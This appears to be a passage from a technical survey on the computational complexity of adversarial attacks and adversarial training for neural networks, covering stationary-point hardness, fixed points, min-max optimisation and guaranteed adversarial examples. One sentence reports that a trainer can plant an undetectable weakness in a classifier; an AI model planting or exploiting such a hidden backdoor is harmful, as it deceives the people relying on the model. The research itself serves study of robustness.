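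This hardness appears only at very high precision. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) gives the standard argument for a function f whose domain has no boundary. Let L bound how fast the gradient of f changes, and let the step size be 1/L. While the gradient has length at least ε, each step lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). If f can fall by at most R, descent reaches a gradient shorter than ε within 2LR/ε² steps. With L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps. With ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps, though this ε adds only about 50 bits to the instance.

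Fearnley and colleagues note that the bounded version is also easy at moderate precision, whereas the min-max problems related to adversarial training can be hard even at that precision. The number of steps also depends on L, which can grow exponentially with a network's depth, so moderate precision alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will be fast. But if L is moderate too, an attack can get close to a stationary point quickly, and the CLS result doesn't explain why it fails. In the two-peak network, the attack quickly reaches the top of a peak but fails because it is the wrong one.

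Removing the boundary puts the problem in a harder class. Hollender and Zampetakis prove that finding approximate stationary points of smooth, bounded functions of two or more unconstrained real variables is PLS-complete. Although constraints usually make optimisation harder, a boundary also adds solutions here, because a point on the boundary can count as a KKT point. Attacks search a bounded region of inputs, so they belong to the CLS case, while training often places no limits on the weights.

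### Local optima in training

Training is also a search for local optima, and *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this search can be hard for a common type of objective. Contrastive learning produces embeddings from comparisons called triplets, in which an anchor item is treated as more similar to a positive item than to a negative one. For example, the anchor and positive might be two crops of the same photograph, and the negative an unrelated photograph.

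In the discrete version, each triplet has a weight, and the goal is to place the items so that the total weight of satisfied triplets is high. A placement is locally optimal if moving any single item can't raise this total. Finding such a placement is PLS-hard, even if all the items lie on a line. The reduction is from the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that moving any one vertex can't increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. Yan and colleagues add heavily weighted triplets that hold a few boundary points in place. In any local optimum, the other items lie to the left or right of these points, and the two sides give the required division.

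The continuous version uses the Triplet Loss. For a triplet with weight w, this is

w · max(d₊² − d₋² + α, 0),

where d₊ and d₋ are the anchor's distances to the positive and negative items, and α is a margin. If the anchor is at 0, the positive at 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, then with w = 1 and α = 0.2 the loss is 0.25 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.09. Finding a stationary point of the total loss is CLS-hard. The problem includes two fixed points, since without them placing every item at the same spot would be a trivial solution.

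Yan and colleagues also show, without any unproven assumption, that local search takes exponential time on some instances. These instances need carefully chosen weights. If every triplet in the discrete version has weight 1, each improving move raises the number of satisfied triplets by at least one, so a search over m triplets ends after at most m moves. The result shows that no efficient method works for every weighted set of triplets, but not that training on ordinary data takes exponential time.

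### Whether a local optimum is easy to check

Problems in PLS and CLS need solutions that are easy to check. For a smooth function, we can check a candidate local optimum by computing the gradient and seeing whether it is close to zero. A ReLU network has kinks, where a unit switches between active and inactive, and its peaks are often at these kinks. In the two-peak network, the slope is +1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks, so an attack that runs until the slope is small would never stop.

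If k units switch at the same input, up to 2ᵏ linear pieces can meet there, and the output might rise on only one of them. The following network, with inputs between −1 and 1, shows how hard this can be to check:

g(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| − c · max |xᵢ|

The sum is over the edges of a graph, and the maximum is over all inputs. At the origin the output is 0. For a triangle with c = 3, changing any one input from 0 to t lowers the output by |t|, but moving from the origin to (t, −t, −t) with t > 0 raises it by 4t − 3t = t. With c = 4, moving from the origin in any direction does not raise the output.

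In general, the origin is a local maximum exactly when no division of the vertices into two groups cuts more than c/2 edges. Scaling the input scales the output, so we need only look at inputs whose largest entry has size 1. Among these, the sum reaches its maximum at an input whose entries are all +1 or −1, where each cut edge contributes 2. Deciding whether every division cuts at most a given number of edges is coNP-complete, so deciding whether the origin is a local maximum is also coNP-complete.

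This derivation follows the pattern of a proof by Tian and So (2025) in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*. They prove that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is coNP-complete for piecewise affine functions, which are continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. For polynomials, the same test takes polynomial time up to degree 3 and is coNP-hard at degree 4.

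A single hidden layer is enough for this kind of hardness. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether such a network ever has a positive output is NP-complete. If the network has no biases, scaling the input scales the output, so a positive output exists exactly when the origin is not a local maximum.

Finding an exact local maximum of a ReLU network is therefore a total problem, but it isn't known to be in TFNP, because no fast checker is known for its solutions. We can instead accept any point where a particular attack stalls, meaning its next step raises the objective by at most ε. If the attack keeps its inputs on a fixed grid, this version is in PLS, since the objective can't keep rising by more than ε. But the attack may stall at a point that isn't a local maximum. On the two-peak network, a step of length 0.5 from x = 1.9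 to x = 2.4 lowers the output from 1.9 to 1.6, so the attack stalls at x = 1.9, short of the peak.

Another remedy is to accept Clarke stationary points. A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the slopes of the linear pieces that meet there is zero. Every local maximum inside the region meets this condition. Tian and So prove that testing for it is NP-complete for piecewise affine functions, so "yes" answers have short witnesses, which can list the pieces and weights that give an average of zero. A short derivation shows that if we ask for a Clarke stationary point together with such a witness, and allow for the region's boundary, the search is in TFNP, because the maximum guarantees that a solution exists and the witness makes it easy to check.

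The drawback is a weaker kind of solution. In the two-peak network, the slopes −1 and +1 meet at x = 3 and average to zero, so the bottom of the valley between the peaks counts as a solution.

Software that computes gradients doesn't remove the difficulty. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But if a program takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as is common, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 at x = 0, and an attack that starts there would stop at once. Tian and So trace the difficulty to this failure of the usual rules for combining slopes. They prove that testing Clarke stationarity is NP-hard even for the training loss of a shallow convolutional network with ReLU units and max pooling.

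Stationarity is easier to test in some cases. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) reports that Yun and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for the training loss of networks with one hidden layer. That test varies the weights and keeps the data fixed, whereas an attack varies the input. It works only at points exactly on a kink, which rounding makes almost impossible to reach. Tian and So therefore developed a version that, under certain conditions, also recognises points sufficiently close to a stationary one.

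Having few variables also helps. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) shows that with d variables and a max-min formula of length s, testing for a local minimum takes time of about s to a power proportional to d. That is polynomial for any fixed d, but useless for an image with 784 pixels. Ye also proves that no algorithm can make this power grow more slowly than d, assuming a similar limit for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph. According to Ye, an algorithm published by OpenAI in 2026 refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that theorists often use for such bounds, but does not contradict the assumption about graphs.

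### How close attacks come on small networks

None of this theory shows how good attacks' local optima are on trained networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured this by comparing attacks with an exact solver. For a given image, they looked for the smallest change that alters the network's classification, measured by the largest change to any pixel. They call the size of this smallest change the decision boundary distance. Any misclassified image that an attack finds is at least this far from the original, so the attack gives an upper bound on the distance.

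Marro and Lombardi tested about 2,300 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained three network architectures in three ways, including two forms of adversarial training. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For each image, they ran six published attacks, added uniform random noise as a seventh, and kept the nearest misclassified image that any of them found. They ran the attacks with "strong" settings and with faster "balanced" ones. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on integer programming, to compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image.

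| Dataset | Settings | Average overestimate | Distances within 1/255 of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Strong | 4.09% | 79.8% |
| MNIST | Balanced | 4.65% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Strong | 2.21% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR10 | Balanced | 2.04% | 98.7% |

The value 1/255 is the smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the strong attacks and the exact solver together used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. So on these networks, the best of several attacks usually comes close to the exact answer with a small fraction of the computing time. Theorems about networks with random weights also predict that short gradient steps often succeed, but Marro and Lombardi tested trained networks.

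Even a small overestimate can hide a counterexample. Suppose the nearest misclassified image is at distance 0.0100, but the nearest one the attacks find is at 0.0104. The claim that no change of up to 0.0102 alters the classification is then false, yet the attacks have not refuted it. Marro and Lombardi state that a failed heuristic attack does not guarantee robustness.

They also found that the overestimates are predictable. On average, a straight line fitted to the attack distances explains more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so one could use it to correct the estimates. But a corrected estimate is still not a lower bound, and the line has to be fitted on networks small enough for the exact solver to handle.

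The averages also leave out images for which the solver could not establish the exact distance, about 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR10 ones. If attacks do worse on these images, the true overestimates are larger than those in the table.

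## Fixed points and adversarial training

A gradient attack raises its objective at every step, so it must eventually stop. Many systems that contain neural networks run in a loop without any quantity that keeps rising. One example is the earlier pair of nodes, where A must match B and B must differ from A. With states 0 and 1, updating both nodes together takes the pair from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). But if the states can take any value from 0 to 1 and each update changes (a, b) to (b, 1 − a), the pair (½, ½) does not change.

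Brouwer's theorem guarantees fixed points like this one. It applies to networks that run in a loop and to adversarial training, in which a network's weights and the attacks on it change together.

### Networks that run in a loop

The function clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If a ReLU network has as many outputs as inputs and we clamp every output, the resulting function f maps the unit cube to itself. Such functions form the family mentioned earlier, for which finding a fixed point is in TFNP.

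The problem of finding a fixed point arises in recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply the same update to an internal state. While the external input stays constant, a fixed point of the update is a resting state. An equilibrium network contains a layer whose output is defined as a fixed point, so running the network requires finding one. In a control loop, a network takes a machine's state as input and outputs an action, which changes that state. If the controller and the model of the machine's response are both ReLU networks, the whole step from one state to the next is also a ReLU network, and its fixed points are the states in which the machine stays put.

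A loop with a single number shows how a fixed point can differ from what the system actually does:

f(x) = clamp(2 − 3x)

This could describe a valve whose controller overcorrects. The only fixed point is x = ½, but a loop that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.8, then to 0, then to 1, and from then on alternates between 0 and 1. Every start other than ½ ends in the same alternation, because each step triples the distance from ½ until the clamp limits it.

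In one dimension, binary search finds a fixed point of f quickly. If f(x) is greater than x at the midpoint of the interval, there is a fixed point to the right. Otherwise, there is one at the midpoint or to its left. In two dimensions, the direction in which f moves a point doesn't tell us which part of the square to discard. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) proves that the problem is already PPAD-complete in two dimensions.

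### Why finding the fixed point is PPAD-complete

In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (2010), Etessami and Yannakakis study fixed points of circuits that add, take maximums and multiply by rational constants. They prove that the resulting class of problems, which they call Linear-FIXP, equals PPAD. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) points out that "linear" here means piecewise linear. ReLU networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, and clamping an output that already lies between 0 and 1 does not change it. Finding a fixed point of a ReLU network whose outputs are clamped to [0, 1] is therefore PPAD-complete.

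The first step in proving that the problem belongs to PPAD is to find a point that f barely moves. Yannakakis describes Herbert Scarf's method for doing this, which is easiest to picture when f maps a triangle to itself. Each point of the triangle has three non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. The method divides the triangle into tiny ones and colours each of their corners 1, 2 or 3, according to a coordinate that f reduces there. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some tiny triangle has corners of all three colours. Inside it, no coordinate can rise much, because f reduces that coordinate at a nearby corner. The three changes add up to zero, so no coordinate can fall much either, and f barely moves any point there.

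We can find this triangle by treating every edge that joins a corner coloured 1 to a corner coloured 2 as a door. A triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other triangle has two doors or none. With a suitable subdivision, a walk that enters from the boundary and leaves each triangle by its other door must end at a three-coloured triangle. The triangles, of which there may be exponentially many, are the vertices of an End-of-Line graph, and the doors are its edges.

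A point that f barely moves can still be far from any fixed point. The function clamp(0.999x + 0.001) moves 0 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore add a second stage. Given a point y that f barely moves, they find the linear piece of f that contains y. For a ReLU network, this means recording which units are active at y. A linear program then finds the point on that piece that f moves least.

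For clamp(2 − 3x), take y = 0.49, which the function sends to 0.53. The piece containing y runs from ⅓ to ⅔, and the linear program returns the exact fixed point, ½. If we start from y = 0.3 instead, the function equals 1 on the whole piece, and the least movement is ⅔, at x = ⅓. This piece has no fixed point, and the method fails because the function moves 0.3 too far. Etessami and Yannakakis rule this out by choosing ε, the largest movement allowed at y, to be smaller than any positive value the linear program could return. Such an ε has a description of polynomial length. The least movement on the piece is at most ε, so it must be 0. Every clamped ReLU network therefore has a rational fixed point of polynomial length.

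For the hardness proof, Mehta starts with a grid of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ points, which a Boolean circuit colours 0, 1 or 2. The fixed-point map moves a point to the right where the colour is 1, up where it is 2, and down and to the left where it is 0. These moves can cancel only where all three colours meet, and finding such a place is PPAD-hard. The map can reproduce the circuit's gates, but the gates take the bits of the point's coordinates as input. These bits jump at the grid lines, and a continuous function cannot jump with them, so the construction reads them incorrectly near the lines. Mehta therefore combines the moves at several sample points, most of which are far enough from the lines to be read correctly.

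Gradient descent is easy at moderate precision, but finding a fixed point can be hard even at that precision. Mehta shows that when the number of dimensions can grow, it is PPAD-hard to find a point that f moves by at most 1/p, for some polynomial p in the instance size.

Fixed points are easier to find when the loop shrinks distances. If f multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 0.9, it has only one fixed point, and applying f 100 times from any starting point reduces the distance to it by a factor of more than 37,000. Engineers can guarantee this by keeping the sum of the absolute weights into each unit at or below 0.9, because ReLU and clamp never increase distances. Yannakakis notes that convergence is slow when the factor is extremely close to 1.

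Networks that multiply activations together, as gated recurrent networks do, can have irrational fixed points. For example, the map from x to (1 − x²)/2 has the fixed point √2 − 1. Etessami and Yannakakis define a larger class, FIXP, for circuits that can also multiply and divide. They show that even finding a point near a true fixed point of such a circuit is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. Whether that problem is in NP has been open since the 1970s. For well-behaved maps, however, finding a point that the map barely moves remains in PPAD.

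### When the fixed point has to be unsafe

A safety analyst might ask whether a machine can come to rest in a dangerous state, which means it has a fixed point in the dangerous region. Fixed points always exist, but there may be none in that region, so this search problem is not total. The derivation below shows how hard the problem is.

Take the network M that counts the true clauses of a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. Add one coordinate t to its input x, and define the loop

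(x, t) → (x, clamp(M(x) − m + 1)).

The loop never changes x, so any x in the unit cube gives a fixed point, with t equal to the clamped value, and finding one takes a single run of M. We call a state unsafe if t = 1. At a fixed point, this requires M(x) = m, and every such x rounds to an assignment that makes all m clauses true. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives an unsafe fixed point. Deciding whether an unsafe fixed point exists is therefore NP-hard.

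For the two-clause formula used earlier, x = (1, 0, 0) makes both clauses true and gives an unsafe fixed point with t = 1. The input (1, 1, 0) makes only one clause true, so t = 0. The fractional input (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) gives M(x) = 1.2 and t = 0.2. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, M never exceeds 7, so every fixed point has t = 0.

The same contrast appears in games. Yannakakis reports that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, while finding one that maximizes a given player's payoff is NP-hard.

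Brouwer's theorem guarantees an unsafe fixed point if the unsafe region is a closed box that the network maps into itself. But checking whether the network maps the box into itself is a verification problem, which is coNP-complete in general. If the loop shrinks distances by a fixed factor such as 0.9, it is easy to decide whether there is an unsafe fixed point. Repeating the loop gets close to the only fixed point, the linear program from the PPAD proof returns it exactly, and a comparison then shows whether it is unsafe.

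### Adversarial training as a fixed-point problem

In adversarial training, engineers train a network on inputs that an attack has altered. Let x be the network's weights, y the changes to all the training inputs, and f(x, y) the resulting loss, which measures the network's errors. Adversarial training is a min-max problem, in which training adjusts x to make the loss small while the attack adjusts y to make it large.

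Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, call a point (x, y) an (ε, δ)-local min-max point if it meets two conditions:

- No allowed change to x alone, of length at most δ, lowers f by ε or more.
- No allowed change to y alone, of length at most δ, raises f by ε or more.

For large δ, such a point may not exist. Let f(x, y) = (x − y)², where x minimizes f, y maximizes it, and both lie between 0 and 1. If x and y differ, x can move to y and reduce f to 0. If they are equal, y can move to the farther end of the interval and raise f to at least ¼. So at every point, at least one of them can gain a lot by moving. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given function has such a point is NP-hard.

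For small δ, a local min-max point always exists, because gradient descent-ascent always has a fixed point and any such point is a local min-max point. The method moves x against its gradient and y along its own at the same time, then returns each to its allowed range. This is a continuous map from the allowed region to itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. At a fixed point, no allowed change to y raises f to first order. Curvature can still raise f, but by at most Lδ²/2 over a distance δ, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. This is less than ε when δ is below √(2ε/L). The same argument applies to x, so the fixed point is a local min-max point.

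For (x − y)², L is 4, so with ε = 0.03 the argument holds for δ up to about 0.12. At that δ, every point with x = y qualifies, because moving either variable by 0.12 changes f by less than 0.015. If δ is below about 0.01, every point in the square qualifies, because f cannot change by 0.03 over such a short distance. Daskalakis and colleagues call this range of δ trivial.

Gradient descent also has fixed points, but it lowers f at each step if the steps are small enough. Descent-ascent has no such guarantee. For f(x, y) = xy and a step size of 0.5, the method moves from (0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.55), circling the fixed point (0, 0) and moving farther from it at each step.

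Training can circle even when a problem is computationally easy. The function xy is linear in each variable, and other methods solve min-max problems of this kind in polynomial time. Daskalakis and colleagues describe oscillating or diverging training as common in min-max problems in deep learning, but this behavior alone does not prove that those problems are hard.

### Hardness when the limits depend on each other

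Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding local min-max points is PPAD-complete even at moderate precision, where finding approximate local minima is easy. Their proof needs coupled constraints, in which the values allowed for the maximizing variable depend on the minimizing variable. Such constraints do not fit adversarial training well, because how much an attack may change each pixel does not usually depend on the network's weights.

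A simpler proof shows what the coupling does. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, use a function of the form

f(x, y) = (x − y) · F(x),

where F is a map whose zeros are hard to find, and the constraints keep x close to y. For the map clamp(2 − 3x), for instance, we could take F(x) = x − clamp(2 − 3x), which is zero exactly at the fixed point ½. The gradient in y is −F(x). The gradient in x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y, which the coupling keeps small. Descent in x and ascent in y therefore both move almost along −F(x), and they can stop inside the region only where F is close to zero. An ordinary gradient cannot follow an arbitrary map in this way, because gradient descent always goes downhill and cannot go around in a circle.

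In the hardness proof, F is a linear map on the cube, so f is a degree-2 polynomial that is linear in y. When x and y are constrained separately, known methods find local min-max points of such functions in time polynomial in 1/ε, so the hardness here comes from the coupling between the constraints on x and y. The table shows how the difficulty depends on the function and the constraints.

| Function | Separate limits on x and y | A joint convex limit on (x, y) | Separate rules, each depending on both x and y |
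|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in x, concave in y | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
| Concave in y only | Polynomial in 1/ε | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Neither | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

The entry for separate limits in the last row best describes adversarial training, because a network's loss is usually neither convex in the weights nor concave in the changes to the input. That case remained open until 2026.

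### Hardness with separate limits

In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (February 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. The earlier approach does not carry over directly because x and y have opposite objectives, so if bringing them closer together helps one side, it hurts the other.

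Bernasconi and Castiglioni start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits that can contain loops. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or "undefined", and the task is to find values that satisfy every gate. In the min-max problem, each node has its own x and y variables. A large distance between them represents 1 and a small distance represents 0.

The function f pushes each node's distance toward the value its gate should give. This can fail if the gate should give 1 but x and y are close together. No function of the kind needed can rule out these failures, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some exist. The reduction therefore builds the linear problem from the 2024 proof into every node, so that any such failure solves that problem instead. Every solution to the min-max problem then solves one of two PPAD-hard problems. Fearnley and colleagues' hardness proof for gradient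 descent hides unwanted solutions similarly, but with a PLS-hard problem.

The gates also interfere with each other, because a node's variables affect the gates it feeds as well as its own. This adds an unknown amount of curvature to f. To handle this, Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node n copies of its variables and add a term Mᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² to each copy, with the numbers Mᵢ spread evenly over a range. The unknown curvature grows only about as fast as log n, so Mᵢ nearly cancels it in some of the copies.

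As a result, no algorithm can find ε-approximate solutions in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. The proof gives no black-box lower bound, because Pure-Circuit has no hidden function to query.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved such a bound in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (May 2026). They add gates to Pure-Circuit that evaluate a hidden Boolean function, which an algorithm can learn about only by querying it. With d variables on each side, every algorithm that uses only the values and gradients of f needs exponentially many queries in d, even when ε is as large as one over a polynomial in d. In minimisation problems, by comparison, projected gradient descent finds approximate stationary points with about 1/ε² queries. The exponential bound relies on no unproven assumption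 and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. Like all black-box bounds, however, it does not apply to algorithms that read the formula for f.

The hard functions in these proofs have many variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues study the smallest case, in which x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1, and prove that finding an approximate fixed point of descent-ascent is CLS-hard. Their construction encodes a directed graph in which a potential rises along each path, and they adapt the gradient-descent proof of Fearnley and colleagues so that y climbs instead of descending. They need a new argument at the boundary, because descent-ascent might not stop where descent in both variables does.

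Kalavasis and colleagues also show that every deterministic algorithm needs at least about 1/√ε queries in the worst case. Making ε 100 times smaller raises this bound about tenfold, whereas binary search on a single number would need only about seven more queries. CLS-hardness is weaker than PPAD-hardness, so the exact complexity of the two-variable case remains open. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, two other papers from 2026 prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic functions, but the number of variables grows with the size of the instance.

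### Why a local min-max point does not establish robustness

All these hardness proofs concern functions that researchers built to encode a hard problem. Adversarial training motivates the work, but the theorems do not show that the loss of a trained network, or of a typical network during training, encodes such a problem. They also concern smooth functions, while the loss of a ReLU network usually has kinks. Engineers often stop training after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they have reached a local min-max point, and the resulting network may still be robust.

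Finding a local min-max point would not prove that the network is robust, either. Suppose the loss depends only on y, through the two-peak network described earlier. At y = 2 the loss is 2, and changing y by at most 1 cannot raise it. Every x therefore gives a local min-max point with y = 2, even though the loss is 4 at y = 6.

A fixed point of descent-ascent can be even more misleading about the attack. For f(x, y) = (x − y)², the method stops at x = y = ½, where the loss is 0. The gradient in y is zero there because y minimizes the loss, which makes it the least harmful attack. Moving y to 0 or 1 would raise the loss to ¼. Finding out how much damage an attack can do to the trained network requires fixing the weights and searching the whole range of allowed changes, which is the original verification problem.

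## Adversarial examples that are guaranteed to exist

An adversarial example is a misclassified input close to a correctly classified one, so the search for one has no solution where the network is robust. But for certain families of networks, theorems guarantee that almost every starting input has an adversarial example nearby. A single gradient step finds one in networks with random weights, whereas finding one in a learning task built from digital signatures would mean forging a signature.

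### One gradient step in a random network

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies each by a random weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The sign of the sum decides the class. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum typically has size about 1. If it is 0.8, an attacker who knows the weights can change the class by shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum. Each shift lowers the sum by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them bring it down to −0.2. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and change the sum by about 0.01.

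The input x here has Euclidean length |x| = 100, and the attacker's change has length 1, which is |x|/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, a change of length |x|/√d would be about 0.3% of the image's length.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that the same scale applies to random ReLU networks whose layer widths decrease quickly from one layer to the next. For any fixed non-zero input, following the gradient for a distance of |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, almost always changes the sign of the output. Most inputs from any distribution therefore have a close adversarial example in most such networks.

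The proof requires only that the gradient not become too short. If |x| = √d, the output almost always has size at most √(ln d). The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with zeros in the columns of inactive units. A random matrix with far fewer rows than columns can still produce every output direction after losing most of its columns, so the gradient stays longer than some constant c near x. Following it for a distance of √(ln d)/c changes the output by at least √(ln d), which is enough to produce an adversarial example.

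Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) replaced the path with one step for networks with one hidden layer, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. When |x| = √d, the output and the gradient both have size about 1. If the activation function is smooth, the gradient changes by at most about 1/√d per unit of distance. With d = 10,000 inputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a step of length 2 changes the gradient by at most 0.02. The network is therefore almost linear over that distance, though it may be complicated over longer ones, and the output moves by 2, give or take 0.04, which is enough to cross zero.

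ReLU gradients jump when a unit switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues treat very short distances separately. They also show that, for ReLUs, the attacker can replace the gradient with a fixed direction that works for most inputs.

Near-linearity also prevents adversarial examples from being much closer than this. If the output is 0.8 and the gradient's length stays below 1.01 throughout the neighbourhood, no input change shorter than 0.79 can alter the class. Such bounds hold for most random networks, but confirming one for a particular network requires bounding its gradient at every nearby point.

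### Deeper networks and other activations

Two later papers removed most of the limits on the network's shape. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves. The table gives the assumptions. All the theorems concern fully connected networks with independent random weights and no bias terms, and hold with high probability for a fixed non-zero input.

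| Theorem | Hidden layers | Activation | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Smooth | Less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | ReLU | From about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
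| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Most continuous functions | Any, provided they grow |

These results are about very large networks. If every unspecified constant in the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues were 1, only networks with more than two million inputs could meet its conditions, even if we allowed a 37% chance of failure.

In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the perturbation size and the required width both grow quickly with the number of layers. They also show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can be almost constant, which leaves no adversarial examples to find. It is an open question how sensitivity changes between these two extremes.

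For general activations, the scale of the input also matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of max(0, t − 1). If |x| is much smaller than √d, every hidden unit receives an input below 1 and outputs 0, so a small change to x has no effect.

### How far trained networks resemble random ones

Daniely and Schacham also tried their attack on trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. The networks had two to eight layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The images were scaled to length |x| = √d = 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This matches the predicted scale even though the hidden layers did not narrow with depth, but it does not establish that near-linearity was the cause.

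Some trained networks are not almost linear over the distance an attack is allowed to move the input. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a network fairly resistant to one-step attacks while attacks with several steps still succeed. If such a network were almost linear over that distance, the extra steps would add little.

Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof that certain ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not robust if they were trained on at most √d examples, where d is the number of inputs, and classify all of them correctly. For images with 784 pixels, that is 28 examples, far fewer than engineers normally use. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training.

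### A task with adversarial examples that are infeasible to find

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed the check, but no efficient attacker can sign a new message. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

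*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to protect a vulnerable classifier h. For each input x, the data source generates a new pair of keys and signs x. The full input consists of x, the signature, and the public key encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise it reports tampering, and the attack fails.

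The attacker may change only a limited number of bits. Changing the signature alone cannot change h(x), and changing x requires forging a signature on the new x, which is infeasible. Replacing the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows requires changing a large number of bits, because the code corrects smaller changes.

Suppose changing 20 bits of x fools h, signatures have 300 bits, and the code corrects up to 1,000 errors. An attacker with unlimited time can change those 20 bits and search the 2³⁰⁰ possible signatures for a valid one, changing at most 320 bits in all. An efficient attacker will almost certainly fail even if allowed to change 1,000 bits.

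The general theorem assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, because the signatures must be very short compared with the input. Under this assumption, efficient attackers succeed at most negligibly more often than h makes mistakes without an attack, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed at least as often as they would against h alone.

A second version always outputs a label. The label is 1 if x comes with a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Each input contains many copies of the signature, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling every copy, which takes too many changes, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can always forge one, which lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50% because half the inputs have label 0. Against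 efficient attackers, accuracy stays almost perfect.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can deliberately plant a weakness that others cannot efficiently detect.

### How artificial the task is

In the first version, h could be an ordinary image classifier, but it remains as vulnerable as before. In the second, the classifier only checks signatures. The protection comes from authenticating the input. If a camera signed its photographs, nobody could alter the files unnoticed, but the camera would also sign a photograph of a stop sign with a misleading sticker on it.

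Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the task may look ad hoc, but reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness at all. They add that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so natural tasks could have a similar gap. It is not known whether image classification has one. They also cite a result that counts against the idea. If the parts of an input are statistically independent and an attack is measured by the number of parts it changes, efficient attacks can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the parts. This result does not apply to inputs that contain a signature, because the signature's bits depend on the rest of the input.

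Garg and colleagues start from tasks for which no efficient learner can produce a classifier that resists even unlimited attackers. This answers another possible objection, that a better classifier might resist such attackers and make the signatures unnecessary. The tasks come from separate work on the limits of the defender.

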